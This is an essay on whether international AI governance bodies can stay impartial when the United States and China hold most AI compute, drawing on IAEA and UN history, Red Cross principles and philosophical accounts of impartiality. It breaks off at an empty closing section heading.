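# Impartiality and Great-Power Capture in International Bodies for AI Governance

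## International bodies and the distribution of AI power

International bodies for AI governance are the organisations, expert panels and regular meetings through which governments try to understand artificial intelligence, agree on rules for it and share its benefits. Most of them are new. The United Nations appointed its first scientific panel on AI in February 2026 and convened all its member states to discuss AI that July. That summer, China and the United States each enlarged its own grouping. Companies in those two countries build almost all leading AI models, and their governments compete over the technology. A body meant to serve every country therefore needs the cooperation of two states that have unusually strong reasons to steer it.

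### The parts of an international organisation

An international organisation is an association that states establish, by treaty or a similar instrument, to pursue shared aims. It has a legal personality separate from theirs, so it can make binding agreements in its own name. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, had an assembly of all members, a smaller council and a permanent secretariat of international officials, and many later organisations have kept this structure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is a useful example because advocates of international AI inspection often point to it.

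An international body starts with a founding treaty. The IAEA's Statute has 23 articles, which set out the agency's objectives and functions, the conditions of membership, the powers of each organ, and the procedures for settling disputes, amending the text and leaving. The states negotiating a treaty choose how tightly it binds them. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020), an early proposal for a global AI agency, uses three measures of this from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal: how precise the rules are, how far they create legal obligations, and whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply them. "Hard" law is strong on all three, and "soft" law is weak on at least one. A government that dislikes a rule can therefore weaken it during drafting by making it vague or voluntary, or by giving no third party the authority to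 interpret and apply it.

The IAEA is based on sovereign equality, the legal principle that all states have equal standing, whatever their population or power. Every member has a seat in its assembly, the General Conference, which meets once a year. The conference elects members of the board, admits new states, can suspend existing ones, and approves the budget or returns it with recommendations. It may discuss anything within the Statute's scope, but on most matters it can only make recommendations (English text in Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974).

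The smaller Board of Governors directs the organisation's ongoing work. It appoints the Director General, sets staff regulations, and can demand the return of nuclear materials and equipment from a state that breaks its obligations. Board seats therefore give states more influence than assembly seats, and equality in the assembly matters even less where an organisation also gives some members' votes more weight.

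The IAEA's board chooses a Director General, subject to the General Conference's approval, to head the secretariat (the permanent staff) for a four-year term. Article VII of the Statute forbids the Director General and the staff to seek or receive instructions from any source outside the agency. It makes competence and integrity the main test in recruitment, but also requires "due regard" to members' contributions to the agency and to a wide geographical spread. The Statute therefore allows members' contributions to influence staffing.

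All three organs have a role in the budget. Under Article XIV, the Director General drafts it, the board submits it to the conference, and the conference approves it or sends it back. The board therefore decides which version the full membership sees.

### What an AI body could do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early and still useful survey of what international bodies could do about AI. The group, which included researchers from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, listed eight functions and sorted them into four model institutions. The eight functions can be grouped into five jobs when considering who might want to distort them.

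The least intrusive role for an international body is to assess the science. Ho and colleagues imagined a commission modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose experts review published research and whose member governments approve the key summaries line by line. They doubted that this design would transfer easily to AI. Climate science is mature enough to shield its assessments from political interests, whereas in 2023 there was little research on the risks of advanced AI and experts disagreed about even the most basic ones. A state with leading AI companies could gain a great deal from a finding that some danger is too uncertain to justify limits, because the finding would carry international scientific authority.

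Setting standards is slower, and Ho and colleagues feared it would be too slow for the technology. Their precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. They noted that states refuse flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification and could treat uncertified AI the same way. If a government got its own companies' existing practice written into the standard, foreign competitors would have to pay to change theirs or lose markets.

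Inspection and enforcement can take mild or severe forms. States might simply report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. An organisation might review national regulators, or its inspectors might visit large data centres, roughly as IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expected governments to fear that others would cheat in secret and that adversaries would learn their secrets. A state that could direct the inspectors would learn about a rival's systems and hide its own. Ho and colleagues found only one measure already in force for controlling the inputs to AI, and it was imposed by states rather than an international body. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands were using export controls to keep certain chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

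Governments could also develop AI jointly. Ho and colleagues cited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion project, as precedents for joint safety research. They warned that companies might not give such a project enough access to their models, and that it might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most useful. The host state would stand to gain early access to the results, first choice of staff and physical custody of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model.

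The last job is to spread the benefits of AI. Precedents include Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. An AI equivalent would buy or build systems for countries that cannot do so themselves. It would also have to pay for training and infrastructure, since access alone does little. Ho and colleagues suggested that access could be a reward for states that join a safety regime. But a dominant member could also use control over access to favour its allies and tie poorer countries to its own chips, cloud services and models for years.

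### Where AI capability lies

Who holds the technology affects how tempting these gains are and how easily a state can pursue them. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's new expert body, reported that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. An AI supercomputer is a large installation of specialised chips on one campus. Developers need this computing power, usually called compute, to train and run AI models.

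The panel took its figure from a data set that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled from company announcements, public rankings and web searches for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The data set is a sample of known systems, not a true ranking of the world's top 500. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it covers 10% to 20% of global capacity as of March 2025; it includes about half of Meta's compute and none of Apple's. They warn that adding a single system can noticeably shift the distribution, but they checked the national shares against other evidence and think they are broadly representative. China's share in the data rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, and they cannot tell whether the rise was real.

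The size of the American lead depends on the unit. The 75% and 15% shares are based on performance in 16-bit arithmetic, in which the American systems had about five times the Chinese total. Pilz and colleagues also converted each system into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, using each chip's performance at the lowest precision it supports. By that measure, the United States had 850,000 H100 equivalents and China had 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

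China's position is the hardest to measure. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treats the Chinese figures in this data as lower bounds because coverage is thin and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Yet Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of China's share, based on customs records and domestic production, was lower than the Scientific Panel's.

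| What the count covers | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | Pilz and colleagues |
| AI compute by final destination, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Notable AI models of 2025, by home of the developer | 59 | 35 | 13 | Scientific Panel |

The two compute estimates are less independent than they look, because three of the supercomputer study's four authors worked at Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve used Epoch AI's data. Much of the public information governments have about the balance of computing power therefore comes from one private research group.

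A machine's location also does not determine who controls it. Epoch AI points out that US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad. American companies often build data centres in other countries, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The US government can put pressure on those firms wherever their machines are, so counting compute by territory probably understates how much of it the government can influence.

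Compute is also an imperfect measure of capability. Epoch AI estimates that most of it probably does not go to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. China produced a third of the notable models of 2025 with about a seventh of the measured compute. The gap between the two powers is therefore much narrower in models than in compute, but both are far ahead of everyone else on either measure.

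Some smaller players do have leverage. The Scientific Panel named three companies that each supply 80% or more of the world market at one step of chip production: ASML in Europe for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in East Asia for manufacturing, and Nvidia in the United States for design. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) confirms that TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, makes almost every leading AI chip. Most countries have nothing comparable. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, cites University of Oxford research showing that only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI development.

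Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, so a state mostly exerts its AI power through firms under its jurisdiction, and those firms have interests of their own. Figures for AI compute also go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI estimates that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, the world would have about eight times as much in December 2026 as in March 2025, the date of the Scientific Panel's headline figure.

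### The bodies of late 2026

The UN General Assembly created two of the main bodies in a single resolution. The Scientific Panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and assess evidence on AI without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together all 193 member states. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in May 2027. Fudan University, in Shanghai, describes the two as complementary, with the panel supplying a common factual baseline and the dialogue giving countries a place to speak "on equal footing".

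*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes other bodies, whose memberships are narrower. ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, launched in July 2026, includes heads of state and government, UN officials, and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. The G7, a group of large advanced economies, runs the Hiroshima AI Process and updated its framework for reporting on AI in May 2026. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body that China proposed setting up in Shanghai, and 29 countries had signed its founding agreement by August 2026. Pax Silica is a US-led coalition on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Its declaration is nonbinding and had 24 signatories by August 2026.

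None of these bodies has inspectors who can enter a data centre. They currently assess, discuss, report and cooperate, which limits what a powerful member can gain from them today but also leaves much of their design open. Ho and colleagues warned that aligned countries might form clubs, which reach decisions more easily but then find it harder to enlist outsiders.

International bodies for AI governance can go wrong because of their own officials or their strongest members. Officials may come to want a larger budget, a longer mandate and the goodwill of the governments that grant both. This raises the question of whether an institution with its own goals can still be impartial, giving equal weight to equal interests regardless of who people are or where they live. A second question is how far the strongest members can shape the body's priorities, membership and decisions to their own advantage,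 given that they have most of the compute and would fare better than other members if they left.

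## What impartiality requires of an institution

To judge whether an institution gives equal weight to equal interests or needs, one has to know whose interests are at stake and in which of its activities. The philosopher Bernard Gert's definition of impartiality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) uses as a starting point, includes both. Under this definition, an agent is impartial towards a group in some respect if its actions in that respect do not depend on which members of the group gain or lose. For example, a professor on a hiring committee ought to be impartial between the candidates when judging merit, and between her own children when caring for them, but she is not expected to be impartial between the candidates and her children.

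Conduct can meet Gert's definition of impartiality and still be wrong. A parent who promises an heirloom to one son, then tosses a coin to decide which son gets it, is impartial between them but breaks the promise. A body that raffled medicines among the sick and the healthy would also be impartial in this sense, but it would ignore need. Giving equal weight to equal needs is a stricter standard, which the Red Cross put in writing about a century after its founding.

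### Aid according to need

The Geneva Convention of 1864 required care for wounded or sick combatants of any nation. Alternatives Humanitaires, a humanitarian review, notes that this clause only banned discrimination, and that the idea of matching aid to need came some 75 years later. The Fundamental Principles that the Red Cross proclaimed in Vienna in 1965 put both ideas under the heading "Impartiality". They rule out discrimination by nationality, race, religious belief, class or political opinion, and give priority to the most urgent cases. A later wording, which the Solferino Academy (2020) reproduces, adds that the movement is "guided solely by their needs" when it relieves individuals' suffering.

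The source of the Vienna text was an earlier book by Jean Pictet, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In *The Fundamental Principles of the Red Cross*, Pictet complained that the text's heading of impartiality combined separate ideas. Non-discrimination means excluding nobody for belonging to a category. Proportionality means equal help for equal suffering and more help for greater suffering. Someone with two pieces of bread who meets two travellers, one who has just eaten and one who has had nothing all day, should give both pieces to the hungry one. Impartiality, in Pictet's strict sense, is a quality of the people who apply these rules, and they lose it when they favour a friend or slight someone they dislike. An institution can therefore go wrong in its rules or in how its officials apply them.

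Pictet acknowledged that money gets in the way of impartiality. During the Second World War, the ICRC delivered vast quantities of relief parcels to prisoners of war, but the parcels came from the prisoners' own countries, so prisoners whose countries could send nothing went without. The ICRC asked donors to let it divert some parcels to the neediest camps, but they seldom agreed. The ICRC kept delivering the parcels because it reasoned that helping some prisoners was better than helping none.

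### Neutrality, independence and sovereign equality

Neutrality means not taking sides in a conflict or political dispute. According to Pictet, a neutral person declines to judge, while an impartial person judges by rules set beforehand. A body that must decide whether a state broke an AI agreement cannot stay neutral on that question, but it can be impartial.

Independence is freedom from instruction or pressure by any government, company or other outside party. This is hard to apply to a body whose members are governments. Pictet argued that an association cannot be independent of its members, because it comes from them, but that it depends on them only to the extent that its statutes give them a part in running it. On that view, a member state may vote against a proposal but may not instruct the staff to drop it. Sovereign equality concerns the members' rights in relation to one another,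 not how the body treats people.

Each of these can exist without the other three. A government ministry that distributes medical AI during a war might be impartial but have none of the other qualities. It takes orders from its cabinet, denounces the enemy and gives other states no vote, yet it sends its systems wherever patients are sickest, including to enemy hospitals. A commercial testing service might have only neutrality. Its owner wants customers on both sides and forbids it to comment on the war, but it serves only those who pay, and the biggest customers have the most votes on its board.

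A rich foundation could also be independent but have none of the other qualities. It could take instructions from nobody, yet campaign for one side, treat only patients of its founder's religion and give states no say. An assembly that gave every state one vote would have sovereign equality, but it would lack the other qualities if the majority condemned one of the warring parties, the staff obeyed their home governments, and each member received the same number of AI systems regardless of how many patients it had.

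The ICRC's *The Fundamental Principles of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement* follows Pictet in classing impartiality as a goal of humanitarian action, and neutrality and independence as tools. The ICRC also accepts that something is not bad merely because it is not neutral. An AI body should likewise be judged first on its impartiality. Its neutrality and independence matter because they help it be impartial and help rival governments believe that it is.

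### Exchanging the names

Impartiality rests on the moral idea that nobody's good counts for more because of who they are. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for self-evident moral principles that were neither circular nor restatements of common opinion. One of the principles he accepted is that one individual's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

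Social choice theorists state this idea exactly, as a condition called anonymity. We can write each outcome as a list with one line per person, recording how ill the person is and what treatment they get. A ranking of outcomes is impartial between persons if exchanging the names on the lines, and changing nothing else, never alters the ranking. In symbols, for any outcomes *x* and *y* and any exchange of names *π*, *x* ranks at least as high as *y* exactly when *π*(*x*) ranks at least as high as *π*(*y*).

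It follows that two outcomes that differ only in who holds which position must rank equally, if the ranking compares them at all. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally ill, and a body prefers treating Ana to treating Ben. If we swap their names, it must also prefer treating Ben to treating Ana. It cannot hold both preferences, so it has to be indifferent between the two.

A practical test of an international body's impartiality is whether it would decide the same way if the states' names were exchanged. Suppose an American company carries out a large training run without reporting it, and the body lets it off with a warning. A Chinese company with the same run and the same record should get a warning too. If the body would have punished the Chinese company, it was partial to the American one. The same reasoning applies if the body is more lenient towards the Chinese company.

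When testing impartiality by swapping one country's name for another's, the hard part is deciding which other facts should change too. Facts that bear on the body's purpose should stay fixed, such as the size of the training run, the danger it posed and the company's past conduct. The country's share of the budget, its alliances and its ability to walk out should change with its name. If those also stayed fixed, a body that sold its decisions to the highest payer would pass, since it would serve any state that paid as much. The same problem arises in philosophy with the demand that moral judgments be universalizable, meaning that a person must endorse them whichever position they occupy. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a racist could satisfy a weak version of this demand by sincerely believing that members of one race matter more and that everyone ought to agree. Besides checking for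 consistency, then, someone has to defend the choice of relevant facts, and for an institution the natural basis for that choice is the purpose in its founding treaty.

Investigators cannot rerun a decision with the states' names swapped, so they would have to compare real cases with similar relevant facts. There may be an innocent explanation when two such cases are decided differently, but a long run of these differences in one state's favour is much harder to explain innocently.

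### Sixty units and three states

Suppose three states share a body that owns 60 units of medical AI capacity, each able to treat 1,000 people. State A has 10,000 people in need, B has 30,000 and C has 60,000, all equally ill. A pays 70% of the budget, B 20% and C 10%. The body could divide the units equally among the states, in proportion to payment, or in proportion to need.

| Rule | Units for A, B, C | People treated in A | People treated in B | People treated in C | Total |
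|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per state | 20, 20, 20 | 10,000 (100%) | 20,000 (67%) | 20,000 (33%) | 50,000 |
| Shares by payment | 42, 12, 6 | 10,000 (100%) | 12,000 (40%) | 6,000 (10%) | 28,000 |
| Shares by need | 6, 18, 36 | 6,000 (60%) | 18,000 (60%) | 36,000 (60%) | 60,000 |

Each of the three rules is impartial between different things. Equal shares are impartial between states, which is sovereign equality applied to goods instead of votes. Shares by payment are impartial between units of money, because a dollar from A buys as much capacity as a dollar from C. Only shares by need are impartial between people, because a patient has a 60% chance of treatment in every state.

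Part of the difference in the totals is waste. A has 10 units it cannot use under equal shares, and 32 under shares by payment. If the body passed these spare units on, using the same rule among the states that still had untreated patients, it would treat 60,000 people under either rule, the same as under shares by need, but patients in C would still do worse. Equal shares would reach 100% of the patients in A, 83% in B and 42% in C. Shares by payment would reach everyone in A and B and a third of those in C. An efficient body can therefore still be partial, and a report that gave only the total number of people treated would not show this.

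Allocating by need also depends on an accurate count of need. Pictet held that impartiality requires a precise and complete examination of the facts. If C's weak health system records only 30,000 of its 60,000 patients, a body that applies the rule faithfully will reach about 86% of the patients in A and B but only 43% of those in C. C then receives over 10,000 fewer treatments than it would with a full count, even though no official has favoured anyone.

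Sometimes the goods cannot be divided. Pictet gives the case of one dose of serum and two patients, where splitting the dose would cure neither. If all 60 units had to run in a single state, placing them in C would treat the most people. The philosopher John Taurek would object that this leaves patients in A and B with no chance. He argued that a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five should toss a coin, so that everyone has the same chance. The equivalent here would be a lottery giving each state one chance in three. Exchanging names cannot settle the dispute because neither answer depends on who anybody is, so impartiality can rule out many decisions and still leave more than one to choose from.

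It also matters who is included. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls impartiality "closed" when only a fixed group's viewpoints are considered, and "open" when outsiders' viewpoints are considered too. A club of A, B and C could share its units by need while a fourth state's patients got nothing. WAICO and Pax Silica both have so few members that even complete fairness among them would leave out most countries.

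### An unequal burden and a targeted rule

Rules that restrict AI are harder to judge than rules that share it out. Suppose a body caps the compute that any developer may use for one training run, because larger runs create a danger that reaches every country. Nine of the ten projects above the cap are in one country, so that country loses far more than any other. The United States is close to this position because of its lead in compute. Despite the unequal burden, the cap is impartial if the body would have adopted it with nine of the projects in China and one in the United States.

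The body still owes a justification to the country that bears the burden. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), the political philosopher Brian Barry proposed that just rules are those that no one could reasonably reject if everyone knew their own circumstances and wanted terms that others could accept too. According to Cross's *A Theory of Impartial Justice* (2001), Barry held that one cannot justify a policy to those who do badly under it merely by pointing to others who do well. A rule that helped 95% of people and harmed the other 5% would not be justified merely because it helped the majority. The body would need reasons that people in the restricted country could accept. It might show that the danger reaches them as well, that no less burdensome measure would work, and that it gave full weight to their lost income and delayed medicines. If it ignored those losses because the country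 was rich, it would be partial against that country.

Critics of Barry doubt that "reasonable" is precise enough to decide anything. Cross reports the philosopher Richard Arneson's objection that the test amounts to following whichever moral rules have the best moral reasons behind them. This is a weakness when two governments each consider the other unreasonable. The test does at least expose special pleading. If China asked for an exemption so that its companies could catch up, or the United States asked for one on the grounds that its companies are more careful, each would have to accept the same exemption for the other on the same facts.

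Suppose that the cap applies only to data centres on a state-owned power grid, and that the delegates who drafted it knew that only one rival's AI industry uses such a grid. The text names no country, officials could apply it without favouring anyone, and it would cover any other state that nationalised its grid. A cap limited to companies worth more than a trillion dollars could target a different rival in the same way.

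Catching rules like these requires swapping the names before drafting starts. The test is whether the same delegates would have chosen grid ownership as the criterion if their own industry relied on a state-owned grid. John Rawls, whose theory of justice Barry was revising, imagined representatives of different societies agreeing on international rules without knowing which society was theirs. Delegates in that position would have no reason to care who owns the grid, because ownership doesn't affect how dangerous a model is.

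In practice, a criterion can track a danger and also hurt a rival. A rule for models that anyone can download has a safety rationale, since the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. If one country released most of those models, its competitors would welcome the rule, but that would not show the rule was partial. A better sign of partiality would be a drafter's refusal to cover an equally dangerous model of its own. Whether a targeted rule also amounts to capture depends on who brought it about and how.

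### Duties to one's own citizens

Many people think that governments should not be impartial, because a state owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners. According to Pictet, Red Cross societies hear this objection whenever they collect money for victims abroad: "Take care of our own people first". Philosophers have defended versions of it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia counts loyalty to family, community or country among the commonly admired forms of partiality. State A, for example, pays for 42 units and could treat everyone at home with 10 of them. Under shares by need, 4,000 of its own patients go untreated, and its ministers have to explain why.

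An impartial international body does not need the uncompromising view that the ministers are wrong to mind. William Godwin defended that kind of impartiality in 1793, arguing that one should rescue an archbishop whose writings benefit thousands from a fire before a chambermaid, even if she is one's own mother. Few people accept this. One can agree with Sidgwick that everyone's good is equally important and still doubt, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel does, that this should dominate all practical reasoning.

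*Mimicking impartiality* (Elster, 2009) quotes Barry's distinction between first-order impartiality, which means not acting on private considerations, and second-order impartiality, which requires rules that people seeking reasonable terms could freely agree on. Rules that are impartial at the second level can permit favouritism at the first. For example, I can claim that everyone should rescue their own wife, though not that everyone should rescue mine. Similarly, all states could agree that each government may look after its own citizens first.

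A common body cannot use that permission, because it has no citizens of its own. If it puts A's patients ahead of C's, it is acting on A's loyalties. Ordinary morality includes the same distinction for people in public roles. *Second-order Impartiality and Public Sphere* (Sládeček 2016) observes that parents may care for their own children and not for others', but must be impartial when they judge a competition in which their child takes part. Similarly, the officials who divide the units may not argue for A's patients, though A's delegate may.

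The objection is also weaker for some decisions than for others. Sládeček notes that public institutions may put citizens' interests first but still owe non-citizens basic moral consideration, including a duty not to harm them. A government therefore has a better case for keeping medical AI within its borders than for exposing other countries to a dangerous system.

A could still refuse to join on these terms. Suppose it demands a guarantee of 10 units, enough for all its patients, with the other 50 divided by need. Coverage in B and C would fall from 60% to about 56%. If A left with its money, the remaining 30% of the budget would buy 18 units and coverage in B and C would drop to 20%, so they would be sensible to accept the guarantee. Barry would call this deal mutual advantage, not impartiality, and Sládeček adds that cooperating with a stronger party can be rational even when that party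 exploits one's weakness. To defend the guarantee as impartial, A would have to show that it would grant C the same guarantee if C had the money and A had the patients.

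## Whether an institution with its own goals can be impartial

Suppose that the officials who divide the 60 units of medical AI want to keep their jobs. State A pays 70% of the budget, so they have a reason to please it that has nothing to do with patients. A sceptic could argue that every international body is in a similar position, and that none can be impartial. The argument has three premises:

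- An institution has ends of its own, such as its mandate, its budget, access to the places where it works, and its survival.
- These ends affect its choices.
- A choice is impartial only if nothing counts in it except the interests of the people it affects.

It follows that an institution is not impartial if its goals are separate from the interests of the people it serves. Some institutions' goals are not separate. For example, a body with a mandate to treat the sickest has a goal that is itself the patients' interest. Pursuing money and access can also serve patients, since an agency without funds cannot treat them.

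The last premise is also too strict. Gert's definition rules out only choices that depend on who gains or loses, and an institution can pursue its own goal without favoring anyone. Suppose the officials hold back 10 units to help the body survive a budget cut and divide the other 50 by need. Coverage falls from 60% to 50% in every state, and 10,000 people lose their treatment, but the officials would allocate the units the same way if the states' names were exchanged.

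Now suppose that they keep no reserve, but move three units from C to A just before A's parliament votes on its contribution. The body still treats 60,000 people, yet coverage rises to 90% in A and falls to 55% in C. This is partial and the reserve is not, although the reserve costs more treatments. (The reserve would be partial in another way if the officials spent it on their own salaries, because they would then be favouring themselves over the patients.)

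Other goals narrow what an institution considers. An AI safety agency might count only the harm that dangerous systems do, and ignore what people lose when a useful system reaches them late. Even if it treated everyone alike within that limit, it could do more harm to countries with few doctors, where people lose the most from the delay. A narrow mandate is easier to defend if another body looks after the interests it leaves out. But if the founders excluded those interests because they knew whose they were, the mandate is disguised favouritism, as with the rule aimed at state-owned power grids.

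A goal makes an institution partial when pursuing it means treating people differently because of who they are or which government represents them. Pursuing budgets and access is dangerous because particular governments control them, which tempts the institution to favour those governments. A sceptic can still argue that institutions usually give in to this temptation, but that claim about their behaviour needs evidence.

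### What officials want

The political scientists Barnett and Finnemore argued in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) that international organisations have agendas of their own. Many scholars of international relations had treated these organisations as tools of states. Barnett and Finnemore drew on the sociologist Max Weber, who thought bureaucracies have power because people obey officials who apply impersonal rules and because officials know things that their political masters do not. Field studies of the World Bank, UN peacekeeping and the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) had all found staff pursuing aims that states had not given them.

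Barnett and Finnemore doubted that officials mainly want bigger budgets and wider remits. Many NATO officials, for instance, opposed the alliance's expansion. Staff also take goals from their professions: doctors learn to value life above all else, and economists learn to value efficiency. The sceptic is right that institutions have their own goals, but some of those goals are moral commitments.

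These commitments can still defeat an organisation's purpose. Barnett and Finnemore described five ways a bureaucracy's culture can do this and called them pathologies.

| Pathology | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules become ends | Staff fit the mission to familiar procedures | UN officials held elections in troubled states even when the evidence suggested it was too early |
| One formula for all | Staff apply general knowledge and overlook local conditions | The International Monetary Fund (IMF) prescribed much the same austerity in Asia's financial crisis as it had in Latin America |
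| Exceptions become normal | Small departures from a rule accumulate until they seem routine | UNHCR gradually lowered its barriers to sending refugees home |
| Insulation | Shared training and weak feedback let staff ignore outside evidence | The World Bank described a Lesotho that suited its own skills but bore little resemblance to the country |
| Clashing cultures | Divisions with different outlooks pull in different directions | In Bosnia, the UN tried to protect civilians and also to avoid taking sides |

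Not all of these make an institution partial. If critics are right, the IMF's mistake was to treat different cases alike. That meets Pictet's standard of non-discrimination but not his standard of proportionality, and the IMF could have done it without favouring any country. The refugee example is more serious, because easier returns suit governments that want refugees to leave, at the expense of refugees who may be in danger. But the evidence for it is thin. Barnett and Finnemore knew of no study of how exceptions become normal in international organisations, and offered UNHCR as a case that came to mind.

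Barnett and Finnemore's own work includes evidence against the sceptic's view. UNHCR's protection officers, who see themselves as the refugees' lawyers, insisted on refugees' rights when the agency's regional bureaus were more willing to risk returns that would satisfy member states. In this case, a professional norm restrained the agency from favouring governments. Barnett and Finnemore accept that an organisation's culture can lead to good or bad conduct, and call the link between bureaucracy and pathology "probabilistic, not deterministic". They expect more trouble where the mission is vague, feedback is weak and one profession dominates. A new AI body could easily meet all three conditions, since there is no agreed way to measure its success and it would have to recruit from a small pool of specialists.

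### Three secretaries-general

A famous dispute over whether international officials can be impartial began in the Congo. In July 1960, the Security Council authorised the UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, to give the newly independent country's government military assistance. The government then split into rival authorities, each with foreign backers. The Council's resolution gave little guidance on which to help, so almost anything Hammarskjöld did would anger some member states.

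That September, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the UN General Assembly that Hammarskjöld had in effect sided with the colonialists. He proposed to abolish Hammarskjöld's post and appoint three people in its place, one each for the Western military alliances, the socialist states and the neutralist states. According to a press report of October 1961, *Soviet 'Troika' Plan Dropped*, each would have had a veto. Khrushchev told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". On this view, an institution can at most balance its officials' loyalties.

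In his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, Hammarskjöld (1961) distinguished two meanings of "neutrality". The first is never taking a stand on a political question. The UN Charter rules this out for the Secretary-General because it lets the Assembly and the Security Council give him political tasks. The second is keeping national interests and ideologies out of every decision. Hammarskjöld considered this kind of neutrality, which combines impartiality with independence, a basic duty of the job.

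The legal basis for that duty is Article 100 of the Charter. It forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to "seek or receive instructions from any government" or from any other authority outside the organisation. They must also avoid any action that might reflect on their position as international officials. Member states promise in return to respect the staff's exclusively international responsibilities and not to try to influence the staff in carrying them out. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and Britain jointly proposed the article in 1945, borrowing heavily from the League of Nations' staff rules.

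Both superpowers later tested the independence of the UN's staff. In 1952 and 1953, American authorities investigated the loyalty of US citizens who worked for the UN. By Hammarskjöld's account, the UN replied that dismissing someone merely because a government suspected them would amount to taking instructions from that government.

Article 100 secures independence, but staff who take no orders can still prefer their own side. Hammarskjöld answered that officials may have sympathies and ideals but, like judges, must watch themselves closely and keep these out of their actions. Two weeks after the lecture, he conceded that in a deep sense there may be no neutral man, but held that a person of integrity can still carry out "neutral action". To rely less on personal judgment, he looked to the Charter and to precedent, consulted governments in private, and set up advisory committees of states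 with opposing views.

Hammarskjöld was right that an official's convictions do not necessarily decide his actions. His comparison with judges is weaker, because a judge hears both parties, gives reasons and can usually be overruled on appeal. Hammarskjöld was carrying out vague mandates for political organs that were often too divided to correct him. He ultimately relied on the official's conscience, which a suspicious government cannot inspect.

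But Khrushchev's remedy would have been worse for impartiality. It treated three groups of states equally, rather than the people living in them, and any group could have vetoed help however badly people needed it. Time's *The Three Horses* reported that Khrushchev called the plan "not negotiable" when he met President Kennedy in Vienna, and that few neutral countries supported it. The Soviet Union dropped the plan after Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961. According to Time, it accepted a single Secretary-General but wanted to require him to consult three assistants on every issue.

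### Promoting and policing nuclear energy

Founders can also build a conflict of goals into an institution. The IAEA's Statute requires the agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not serve any military purpose. The agency therefore helps states acquire nuclear technology and also checks what they do with it. Officials who want nuclear power to spread have a reason to play down its dangers, or to hesitate over a suspicious finding in a country where they have worked for years.

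The United States once gave a similar pair of tasks to its Atomic Energy Commission. Critics complained that the commission could not strictly regulate an industry it also promoted. In 1974 Congress broke up the commission and gave the regulation of civilian reactors to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The IAEA both promotes nuclear power and checks that states don't use it to make weapons. Whether this double mandate makes it partial depends on who would benefit from any leniency. If its inspectors were equally slow to suspect every state with a reactor, they would be biased towards nuclear power and people everywhere would be less safe, but the agency would still be impartial between states. If they went easier on the states that hosted the agency's largest projects, they would be partial. The double mandate alone shows only that the agency has a temptation to be lenient, so testing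 for partiality would require comparing how it handled similar breaches by states with large and small projects.

Combining the tasks also has some merit. Technical help gives states a reason to let inspectors in, and an inspectorate is useless without access. The Statute implies that assistance should give way to safeguards, since it allows the board to suspend assistance to a state that breaks its safeguards obligations.

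An AI body would face the same tension if it offered access to advanced systems as a reward for joining a safety regime, as Ho and colleagues suggested. Its staff would want as many members as possible, and every penalty would risk losing one. They would be most reluctant to lose the United States or China, whose absence would damage the scheme most. The founders could limit this by fixing in advance which breaches end a member's access, leaving staff less discretion to favour a powerful member.

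### Silence in Sri Lanka

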